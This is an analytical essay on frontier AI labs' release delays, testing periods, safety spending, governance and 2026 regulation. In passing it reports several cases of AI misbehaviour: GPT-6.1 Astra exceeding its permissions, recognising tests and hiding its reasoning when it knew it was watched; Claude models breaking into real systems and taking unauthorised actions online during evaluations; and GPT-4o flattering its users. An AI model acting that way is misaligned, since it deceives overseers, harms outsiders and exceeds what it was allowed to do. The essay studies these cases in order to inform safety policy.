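The essay persuaded few of Anthropic's critics. Nolan noted that the company faced growing criticism from an AI safety community it had once considered its closest ally. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that outsiders can't easily see. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic's warnings often come close to a product launch or a fundraising event, but conceded that it couldn't prove the timing was deliberate.

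### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security researchers may use it once the company clears it for internal use. Mathur reports that Anthropic could lengthen the wait over time, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

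The wait addresses some of the risks of using a model internally before testing is finished, at very little cost. Researchers can go on using the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research faster by a fraction *g*, they finish the two weeks behind by 14*g* days of work at the old speed. Once they have the new model, making that up takes

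$$\frac{14g}{1+g} \text{ days.}$$

| Speedup from the new model | Time lost to the wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days |
| 20% | 2.3 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days |
| 100% | 7 days |

The last row is an extreme case. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI assistance explained much of the change. A single model would have to produce that whole year's acceleration for the company to lose even one week by waiting.

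A rule with little downside for the company is easier to keep, and testers may benefit from two weeks without pressure from colleagues who want the new model. But 14 days include only ten working days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators. The company also has to decide which research counts as safety work. A better method of training a model to follow instructions, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches complains that nobody has promised to check compliance with the 14-day rule or publish a log of which jobs used the model.

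### The delays side by side

The table includes one case from earlier in the year, when OpenAI briefly restricted GPT-5.6 at the American government's request.

| Case | Trigger | Length | What the company delayed | What stayed on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Precaution | About six months | Release | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, February–June 2026 | Own assessment of its hacking ability | About four months | General release | Opus 4.6, then 4.7 and 4.8 |
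| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Outside request | 13 days | General release | GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Incident | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Some training | Earlier models |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Incidents | Several weeks | Outside hacking tests and riskier training | Earlier models |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Incidents | Not established | Training, tests and tool use | Earlier models |
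| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Own tests | Not established | Release | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Not established | Release | Earlier Muse models |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Not established | Not established | General release | Earlier Gemini models |
| Anthropic's newer models, autumn 2026 | Own finding that misuse filters were too weak | Not established | General release | Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |
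| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Precaution | At least six weeks | Training | Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |

Only three of these cases are release delays of known length. One lasted 13 days, and another involved a company with no products. Mythos is therefore the only established case of a company with a large business holding back a finished model for months.

### What the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That fits Epoch's index, in which the median leader since early 2024 stayed in front for about seven weeks. A six-week delay could use up most of that lead.

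Based on Anthropic's growth in October, the earlier estimate was that each day's delay to an important model costs at most $43 million or $320 million in sales, depending on how long the gap lasts. Over six weeks, that comes to $1.8 billion or $13.4 billion, which is about eight days or two months of revenue at October's run-rate. Like the daily estimates, both totals are probably too high.

The cost may be even smaller because this delay came at the start of training. Anthropic can use the six weeks to prepare a better run, and it might use some of the pretraining chips to serve customers instead, which would help because it had just paid high prices for extra capacity. But it hasn't said how those chips were being used, and it would still lose any customers who left in 2027 because a rival's model was newer.

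Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but we can't tell from the rise whether investors liked the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Investors had also been able to read about the delay for a month already. If they had considered it disastrous, the share price would probably have shown it by then.

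The cost of OpenAI's pauses is harder to estimate. Its revenue reached a record of about $10 billion in the third quarter, but the broader pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came at the very end of the quarter, so most of their effect would appear later. The pauses didn't cut the company off from the investors it depends on, since in November it still raised $11 billion at a valuation almost 50% higher than in March.

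Anthropic's timing also helped, whether or not it was deliberate. OpenAI had paused training and shelved a flagship model only weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own delay, so Anthropic's customers had less reason to leave. The third premise therefore looks weaker for delays of a few weeks, especially when rivals delay too. None of these cases shows what a company would lose by waiting six months while its rivals carried on.

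### Why the companies waited

The hopeful interpretation is that companies will accept delays despite commercial pressure when they can see a danger. Mythos is the best evidence for this. Anthropic held the model back months before the summer's break-ins, because of what it could do rather than anything it had done to outsiders. OpenAI's researchers likewise stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results.

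A more sceptical interpretation is that companies wait after an embarrassing incident, and when they have another product to sell. Most of the delays in the table came after July 2026. Anthropic's training delay partly fits this interpretation too, although no incident at Anthropic caused it and Amodei, the company's chief executive, described it as purely proactive. In September he had named the Hugging Face attack, an incident at OpenAI, as one of two things that convinced him AI companies had to slow down, and he wrote that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

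A company that releases a new model every two months always has a recent one on sale, so nearly every delay will happen while it has a substitute to sell. This weakens the point about substitute products. GPT-6.1 Sol may have made it easier to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have released Astra without it. The first Claude is the only case where a company had nothing else to sell. Anthropic still delayed it, though it was then a small start-up that nobody expected to earn billions.

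A better test would be whether a company held back a model it badly needed. Anthropic was close to needing one that badly in September 2026, when its growth had slowed and users were unhappy with its recent models, and it released Opus 5.5. There is no sign that Opus 5.5 was dangerous or that anyone asked for more time to test it, so the release wasn't necessarily wrong. But the delays Anthropic did accept affected a model it could do without for a few months and one it hadn't started to train.

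Both interpretations also depend on someone noticing the danger. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra only because its tests caught the model exceeding its permissions, and it paused training in August only because a break-in exposed a problem that its testing had failed to contain. A company that cuts its tests short and finds nothing has no reason to delay, and outsiders cannot distinguish its release from that of a safe model.

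Companies also choose which delays to talk about. Amodei published his list of nine costly decisions while defending Anthropic against a critic, and Zuckerberg mentioned Muse while arguing against an industry slowdown. Most of the accounts of hurried launches in the previous section came from unhappy employees, so we can't determine whether AI companies usually wait or hurry by counting cases.

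## The case that selling models helps safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that selling frontier models can help safety, while most objections to selling them rest on the assumption that safety would do better if companies sold less. Sales can keep a careful company among the leaders, customers can reveal faults that testers missed, and businesses may pay more for a model they can depend on. If these claims are right, the benefits might justify losing some testing time.

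### A careful company among the leaders

In March 2023, the month it put Claude on sale, Anthropic explained why a company worried about AI should build it. A major reason for its existence, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is that safety research has to involve frontier models. Once the cost of those models comes in, the argument has four steps:

1. Some dangers appear, and some safety methods work, only in the most capable models.
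2. Safety researchers need to build such models, because the access that customers get isn't enough to study them properly.
3. Building them costs so much that the company has to sell them.
4. What the company learns, and its influence over rivals and lawmakers, does more good than its presence does harm by speeding up the race.

Of these arguments, the need to study the strongest models is the best supported. Anthropic's examples included debate, a method that works only with large models, in which models argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Later tests also support it. Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations more often than its predecessor did, and nobody could have studied that problem in a model too weak to recognise a test.

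It is less clear that safety researchers have to build the models themselves. Anthropic wrote that they do for work such as fine-tuning and interpretability (working out what a model's internal calculations do). But outside researchers can get much more access than customers do. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and could read its full reasoning. If every developer allowed still deeper access, researchers could study frontier models without adding another competitor. Developers can still refuse access, though, which isn't a risk for a company studying its own model.

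A developer can study a model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research while keeping it off the market. Developers need sales later, when the next model costs several times as much. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without a product to sell, but far less than rivals that have customers.

Critics object most to the claim that Anthropic does more good than harm. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch's index. Later leads have been much shorter. The timing is consistent with the critics' view, but Google was also trying to catch up with OpenAI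 and might have overtaken GPT-4 soon afterwards.

The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a newcomer would have to achieve to avoid lowering safety. In the model, when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, adding a fifth team lowers everyone's safety by 20%, unless it also makes the teams mind losing 20% less. A company that its rivals trusted might manage that. But the model treats all teams alike, so it leaves out any extra care the newcomer takes with its own AI.

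Anthropic's influence on its rivals is hard to measure. Other developers have adopted similar safety frameworks, but Dubach's *Two Anthropics* points out that shared pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance. In a better example, from September 2026, Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the White House soon brought in the heads of the biggest AI companies, who promised to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A small research institute would probably not have got that response. But the companies only made a promise, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of their chips, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction".

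Anthropic has also donated to Public First Action, a political group. It wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, penalise unsafe practices and block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These rules would bind Anthropic too, which makes its support more believable, although a rich company can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford to follow.

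If, as this argument holds, a careful company's influence depends on staying near the front, it can be careful only as long as that doesn't make it fall behind. Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week a company waits, rivals may win over its customers, investors and best researchers. The more good a company thinks its position does, the more easily it can justify a release that protects that position.

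### How much goes to safety

If Anthropic stays at the frontier partly to do safety research, its spending should reflect that. Its filing doesn't include a figure for safety research spending, but in September 2026 the company published the percentages of its compute that went to some uses.

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6% of research compute went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations in a sample week of July. Of the research compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety projects. The two shares overlap, so they can't be added together.

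If 6% was typical, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on compute for safety research in the first half of 2026, or about 2 cents of each dollar of revenue. This figure is rough because it relies on the earlier estimate of at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. It's a lot of money for safety research, but Anthropic's other AI research used almost 16 times as much compute.

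The 6% figure may understate Anthropic's safety effort. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a huge model, Infobae notes, so safety may take up a larger share of the company's researchers than of its chips.

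The safety share of research compute in a single week can also be misleading. Suppose a training run that uses half the research chips ends, and the company switches those chips to serving customers. That share would double from 6% to 12% without anyone doing more safety work.

A company can also change its reported safety share by choosing what to count as safety and what total to compare it with. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited breakdowns of their compute, and gives the example of an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research and 4% for filters that catch misuse. If all of the other research is about safety, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4% of all compute, 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute with the filters included.

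Even an auditor would struggle to decide which research belongs in which group. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel work that speeds up AI. Anthropic errs in the same direction when it classifies mixed projects.

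So far, Anthropic is the only source for the 6% figure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated a slowdown, which suggests that competition affects how it divides its resources now.

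OpenAI has reported that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure covers monitoring models while they work, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI does more safety research than Anthropic.

OpenAI had also promised a fifth of its compute to the safety team that Leike co-led, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise. Managers turned down the team's requests for more compute, and a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. After he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind".

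| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety's share of AI research compute in one week | Staff, customer service, and work that helped safety and capability equally |
| Anthropic, 12% | Safety's share of the research compute that AI agents directed | Research compute that people directed |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Extra compute for new safety monitoring | Safety research |
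| OpenAI's promised 20% | Compute for one safety team | What the team actually received |

None of these figures measures how long or how well a company tests a model before release. But Anthropic's 6% makes it hard to argue that sales mainly pay for safety research. It fits better with the argument in *Core views*, in which most of the other 94% goes to producing a frontier model worth studying.

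### Learning from customers

OpenAI releases models in stages and learns from how people use them, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The reasoning is that testers can't predict everything millions of people will do with a model. A limited release exposes some of the faults testers missed while those faults can still do little harm, and the company can apply what it learns before it builds a more dangerous model.

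This argument is stronger for models that can recognise tests. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If tests no longer show how a model normally behaves, the company may learn more from ordinary use. But Rodriguez also reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Learning from ordinary use then means testing the model on customers and everyone else it affects. A company can learn some of the same things by first monitoring how its own staff use the model.

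Releasing a model also lets the public see what it can do. Westover and Sheffield want to limit research that makes models more capable, but they would exempt some product work, partly because giving outsiders access spreads both power and information.

Releasing a model slowly can prevent a great deal of harm, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose customers have *U* conversations a day, a share *f* of them use the new model, and a fraction *r* of those go wrong. The company notices the fault after *n* bad conversations and then takes *d* days to withdraw the model. The total number of bad conversations is

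$$n + fUrd.$$

Suppose a fully released model handles one billion conversations a day, and a fault affects one in every thousand. The company notices the fault after 10,000 bad conversations, then takes three days to withdraw the model. If everyone gets the model at once, about three million conversations go wrong. If 1% of customers get it first, the company takes a day to notice the fault instead of about 15 minutes, but only 40,000 conversations go wrong because far fewer customers use the model while it is being withdrawn.

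However, a slow release doesn't reduce *n*. For a fault that could help someone start an epidemic, even one bad conversation may be too many. And if customers enjoy a fault, they may take a very long time to report it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI ran into the second problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

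OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model's flattery came partly from trying to please customers. The company had started to reward the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone. User feedback is one of the main benefits of releasing a model, but here it helped cause the flattery.

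OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

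Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore foreseen this behaviour, but it didn't check whether the update followed the rules.

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that a weekend of ordinary use established that OpenAI's update was sycophantic, which weeks of preparation had not done. (OpenAI hasn't said exactly how long it tested the update.) More time with the same tests would probably have made things worse, because if people prefer flattering answers, asking more of them only makes the company more confident in the flattering model. Extra time would have helped if OpenAI had used it to investigate the experts' doubts and write a test for sycophancy, as it did after withdrawing the update.

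The case also reflects poorly on how OpenAI released the model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company gave the update to its users within two days. Releasing it to just 1% of them would have reached five million people. OpenAI later planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback, which could reveal more than a thumbs-up because volunteers can explain what they dislike about an answer. It also decided that problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even when users' ratings were good.

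OpenAI could undo the update in a day, but many dangers can't be reversed that quickly. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years and led its work on safety transparency, criticized iterative deployment after leaving in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that he called the company's approach reactive because it fixes problems only once they appear. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in backups so that one failure doesn't become a disaster.

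Those industries also learned much of what they know from accidents. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown, so companies can't count on learning from it afterwards. One of his examples is the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents carried out during an evaluation. It therefore isn't quite a case against selling models, but it supports his wider complaint that OpenAI waited for something to go wrong.

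### Safety that customers pay for

Making a model safer can also make it easier to sell. Training with human feedback turned GPT-3.5 from a program that continued text into an assistant that people wanted to use. People in AI safety have argued about whether developing that method was safety research, because it also made money. Anthropic wrote that it was, and hoped that developers would invest more in safety if they saw such research making models more valuable.

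This works only if customers can recognise a safer model and have a reason to want one. A company will notice if a coding agent deletes its files, and may switch to a rival, but it is much less likely to notice if the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital. The table shows how the incentive varies.

| Fault or risk | Would the customer notice? | Who bears most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|
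| The model makes up facts | Often, if someone checks | The customer |
| An agent exceeds its permissions | Usually, on the customer's own systems | The customer, and sometimes others |
| The model flatters its user | Often not, and the user may enjoy it | The user and people around them |
| The model helps with a cyberattack | The customer may be the attacker | Outsiders |
| A model breaks out during a test | No, because it isn't on sale yet | Outsiders |
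| Thieves steal the model's weights | Probably not | The company and outsiders |

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 are examples of harm to outsiders. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during evaluations because someone had misconfigured the testing environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The owners of the affected systems hadn't chosen Claude and couldn't punish Anthropic by cancelling a subscription.

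There is little sign that customers left Anthropic over the three cases it disclosed on July 30. Its revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. That was slower than before, but the disclosure was only one of several possible causes. Some customers may have left without saying why.

Customers can pay for models that are less safe. Filters that block dangerous requests also block some harmless ones, so a business may prefer a supplier with looser filters. People who tried the version of GPT-4o that flattered users liked it, at least at first. In such cases, developers have to choose between what sells and what they think is safe.

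In the earlier model of testing, *s* is the share of the harm that the company bears. Customers increase *s* only when they suffer the harm themselves or care about those who do. Lawsuits and regulation could make the company pay for the rest. Without them, sales give the company much more reason to fix a careless coding agent than to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt people who aren't its customers.

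The delays of 2026 partly fit this pattern. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, a fault that could have damaged customers' own systems. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos doesn't fit. Many customers would have paid for a model that was unusually good at hacking, and most of the danger was to other people, so Anthropic must have had some reason to restrict it other than pleasing customers.

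## Rules and promises that protect testing time

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos, but it could choose differently with its next model. A rule would better protect testing time if it set a minimum number of days for testing, or if it let someone with no stake in sales stop a release. The rule would also have to apply to Anthropic's competitors, because a company that is careful on its own may lose out to less careful ones.

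In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to help develop ways for all of them to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

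### Companies' own frameworks

The earliest safety frameworks had rules about how often to test. Anthropic's, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power. OpenAI's, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. A company can follow such a rule and still give its testers only a week each time.

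OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the month it released o3. The new version lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is partly reasonable, because one company's safeguards achieve less if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. But OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, and its promise now depends partly on how careful other developers are.

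Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported that its new policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Leads at the frontier are usually short, so this condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time. The company has still voluntarily accepted delays since then, including the one to its next model's training.

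Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that a young industry will score badly against much older ones. But a company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have promised much more using only commitments that others had already made.

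Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than what companies do, so a low score doesn't prove that a company tests badly, but it does mean that outsiders can rarely tell whether the company has broken a commitment. Anthropic's score of 34% also predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework.

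### Who controls the company

The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November can't vote for a faster release schedule. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the seven founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Google and Amazon hold shares that normally have no votes, according to Mowshowitz.

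The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. The directors it chooses could replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a launch, but the trustees don't decide when a model is ready. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body.

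Anthropic's founders can therefore ignore shareholders who want them to hurry, though they are almost as free to hurry if they choose. If the group that holds the special share includes fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears and the trust has much more power. This arrangement does not protect the company from losing customers or from the bills for its computing contracts.

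The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints OpenAI's directors, has more direct power over release dates. It can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds, under commitments that OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. In November, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever used this power. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the committee may not have needed to step in.

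A veto also depends on the committee getting test results early enough to study them. Before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI's testers warned the company's internal review group that it would have little time to study the results. A committee in that position could still block a launch, but it would have to do so based on results it had barely read.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to setting a minimum testing time. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The code's guideline is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to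 be safe and for companies that can't find anyone qualified.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the AI Act, but it can show that it does in another way, so the 20-day guideline doesn't apply to it directly.

Anthropic had already signed the code when it gave Apollo only eight full working days with early versions of Opus 4.6. This doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the code, because 20 working days is only a guideline and Anthropic's own testers may have had longer. But signing didn't guarantee every outside evaluator 20 days.

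American states have concentrated on disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which Anthropic supported. He argued that developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could later use the evidence to write stricter rules. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

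| Law or code | Disclosure | Outside checks | Minimum testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Framework goes to the AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 20 business days, as a guideline |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework and reports | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Public framework and reports | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Not established | Not established |

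Disclosure rules can still protect testing a little. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish its safety framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. If a company has publicly promised four weeks of tests, cutting them to one week could be illegal. But a company can avoid that risk by promising less. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

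The fine is also small compared with the cost of waiting. In the starting case of the earlier testing model, each day of delay costs a company $10 million. If the company skipped the last week of its promised tests, it would save $70 million and risk a $1 million fine, assuming the state treated the week as one violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion even counting only its 2026 turnover up to September, which is enough to outweigh the savings if the company thinks the EU would really impose it.

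### A review period that shrank from 90 days to 30

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites AI developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* reports that officials can access a model for up to 30 days before it goes to the company's trusted partners. The review is voluntary and focuses on hacking ability. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or advance approval (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

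An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), Trump had planned to sign that draft on May 21, but Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks phoned him first and argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Industry executives wanted about two weeks, but OpenAI supported the original version.

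The dispute is good evidence that some AI companies think a few weeks' delay would hurt them a lot. It fits less well with the idea that companies hurry because they need revenue from models to buy compute. Meta could pay for compute from its advertising income, yet its chief executive lobbied for a shorter review. OpenAI needed the money far more but was willing to accept the longer review.

The American government can expect at most 30 days under the order. That is 20 to 22 business days, about the minimum that the EU code recommends.

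### The government's interventions in June

Ten days after the order, the government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already on sale, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the restriction disproportionate. According to *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (NDTV Profit, 2026), a partner that CNN identified as Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

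The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days. Neither the department nor Anthropic explained what technical changes had satisfied the department. The government had used its export powers, and the restrictions applied only to Anthropic, so rivals could keep selling. Anthropic had launched the models only three days before the order. A company that fears such a shutdown has a financial reason to test its safeguards for longer, but it can't prepare well if the government hasn't published the standard it must meet.

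Later that month, the government made a milder request, asking OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

It was only a request, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The executive order also gave officials until August to design the voluntary review, and they hadn't finished. Altman accepted the need for safety testing but objected to the method. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

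The two governments with large testing institutes, the American and the British, otherwise rely on AI companies to cooperate. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The British institute was unable to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Access to a model lets an institute find and report problems, but doesn't let it delay the release until testing is finished.

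### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

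Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies neither a common auditor nor a common testing method. The accord also sets no minimum testing time. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, which could mean delaying a model, but a committee that found no time to investigate would still comply with the accord's text. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

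Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google seems to have pressed ahead, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another repost that deserves some caution. These releases didn't break the accord, which has no rule about how often companies can release models.

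### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would turn promises into law. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would require large developers to disclose which risks they had assessed before releasing a model, what they found and what they did about it. Independent auditors would check every six months whether each company was following its own safety plan, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. At OpenAI's recent pace, three or four main models would come out between audits, so an auditor would often discover a rushed test after customers had moved on to the next model.

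The draft covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company with nothing to sell, like Safe Superintelligence, could build a dangerous model and escape the rules. The draft would also bar states for three years from passing laws about how companies develop models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which critics found hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

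Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed stricter rules in 2025. Their bill would require developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would apply to any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, whatever the developer earns.

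Anthropic quietly showed lawmakers its own draft bill in October. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so. June's order against Anthropic would probably have been much harder to issue under this bill.

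Under the bill, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. But testers most need extra time when results are uncertain, and uncertain results wouldn't meet the bill's standard. In 2025, for example, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator with a result like that would have reason to worry and to want more tests, but could hardly tell a judge that the risk was imminent.

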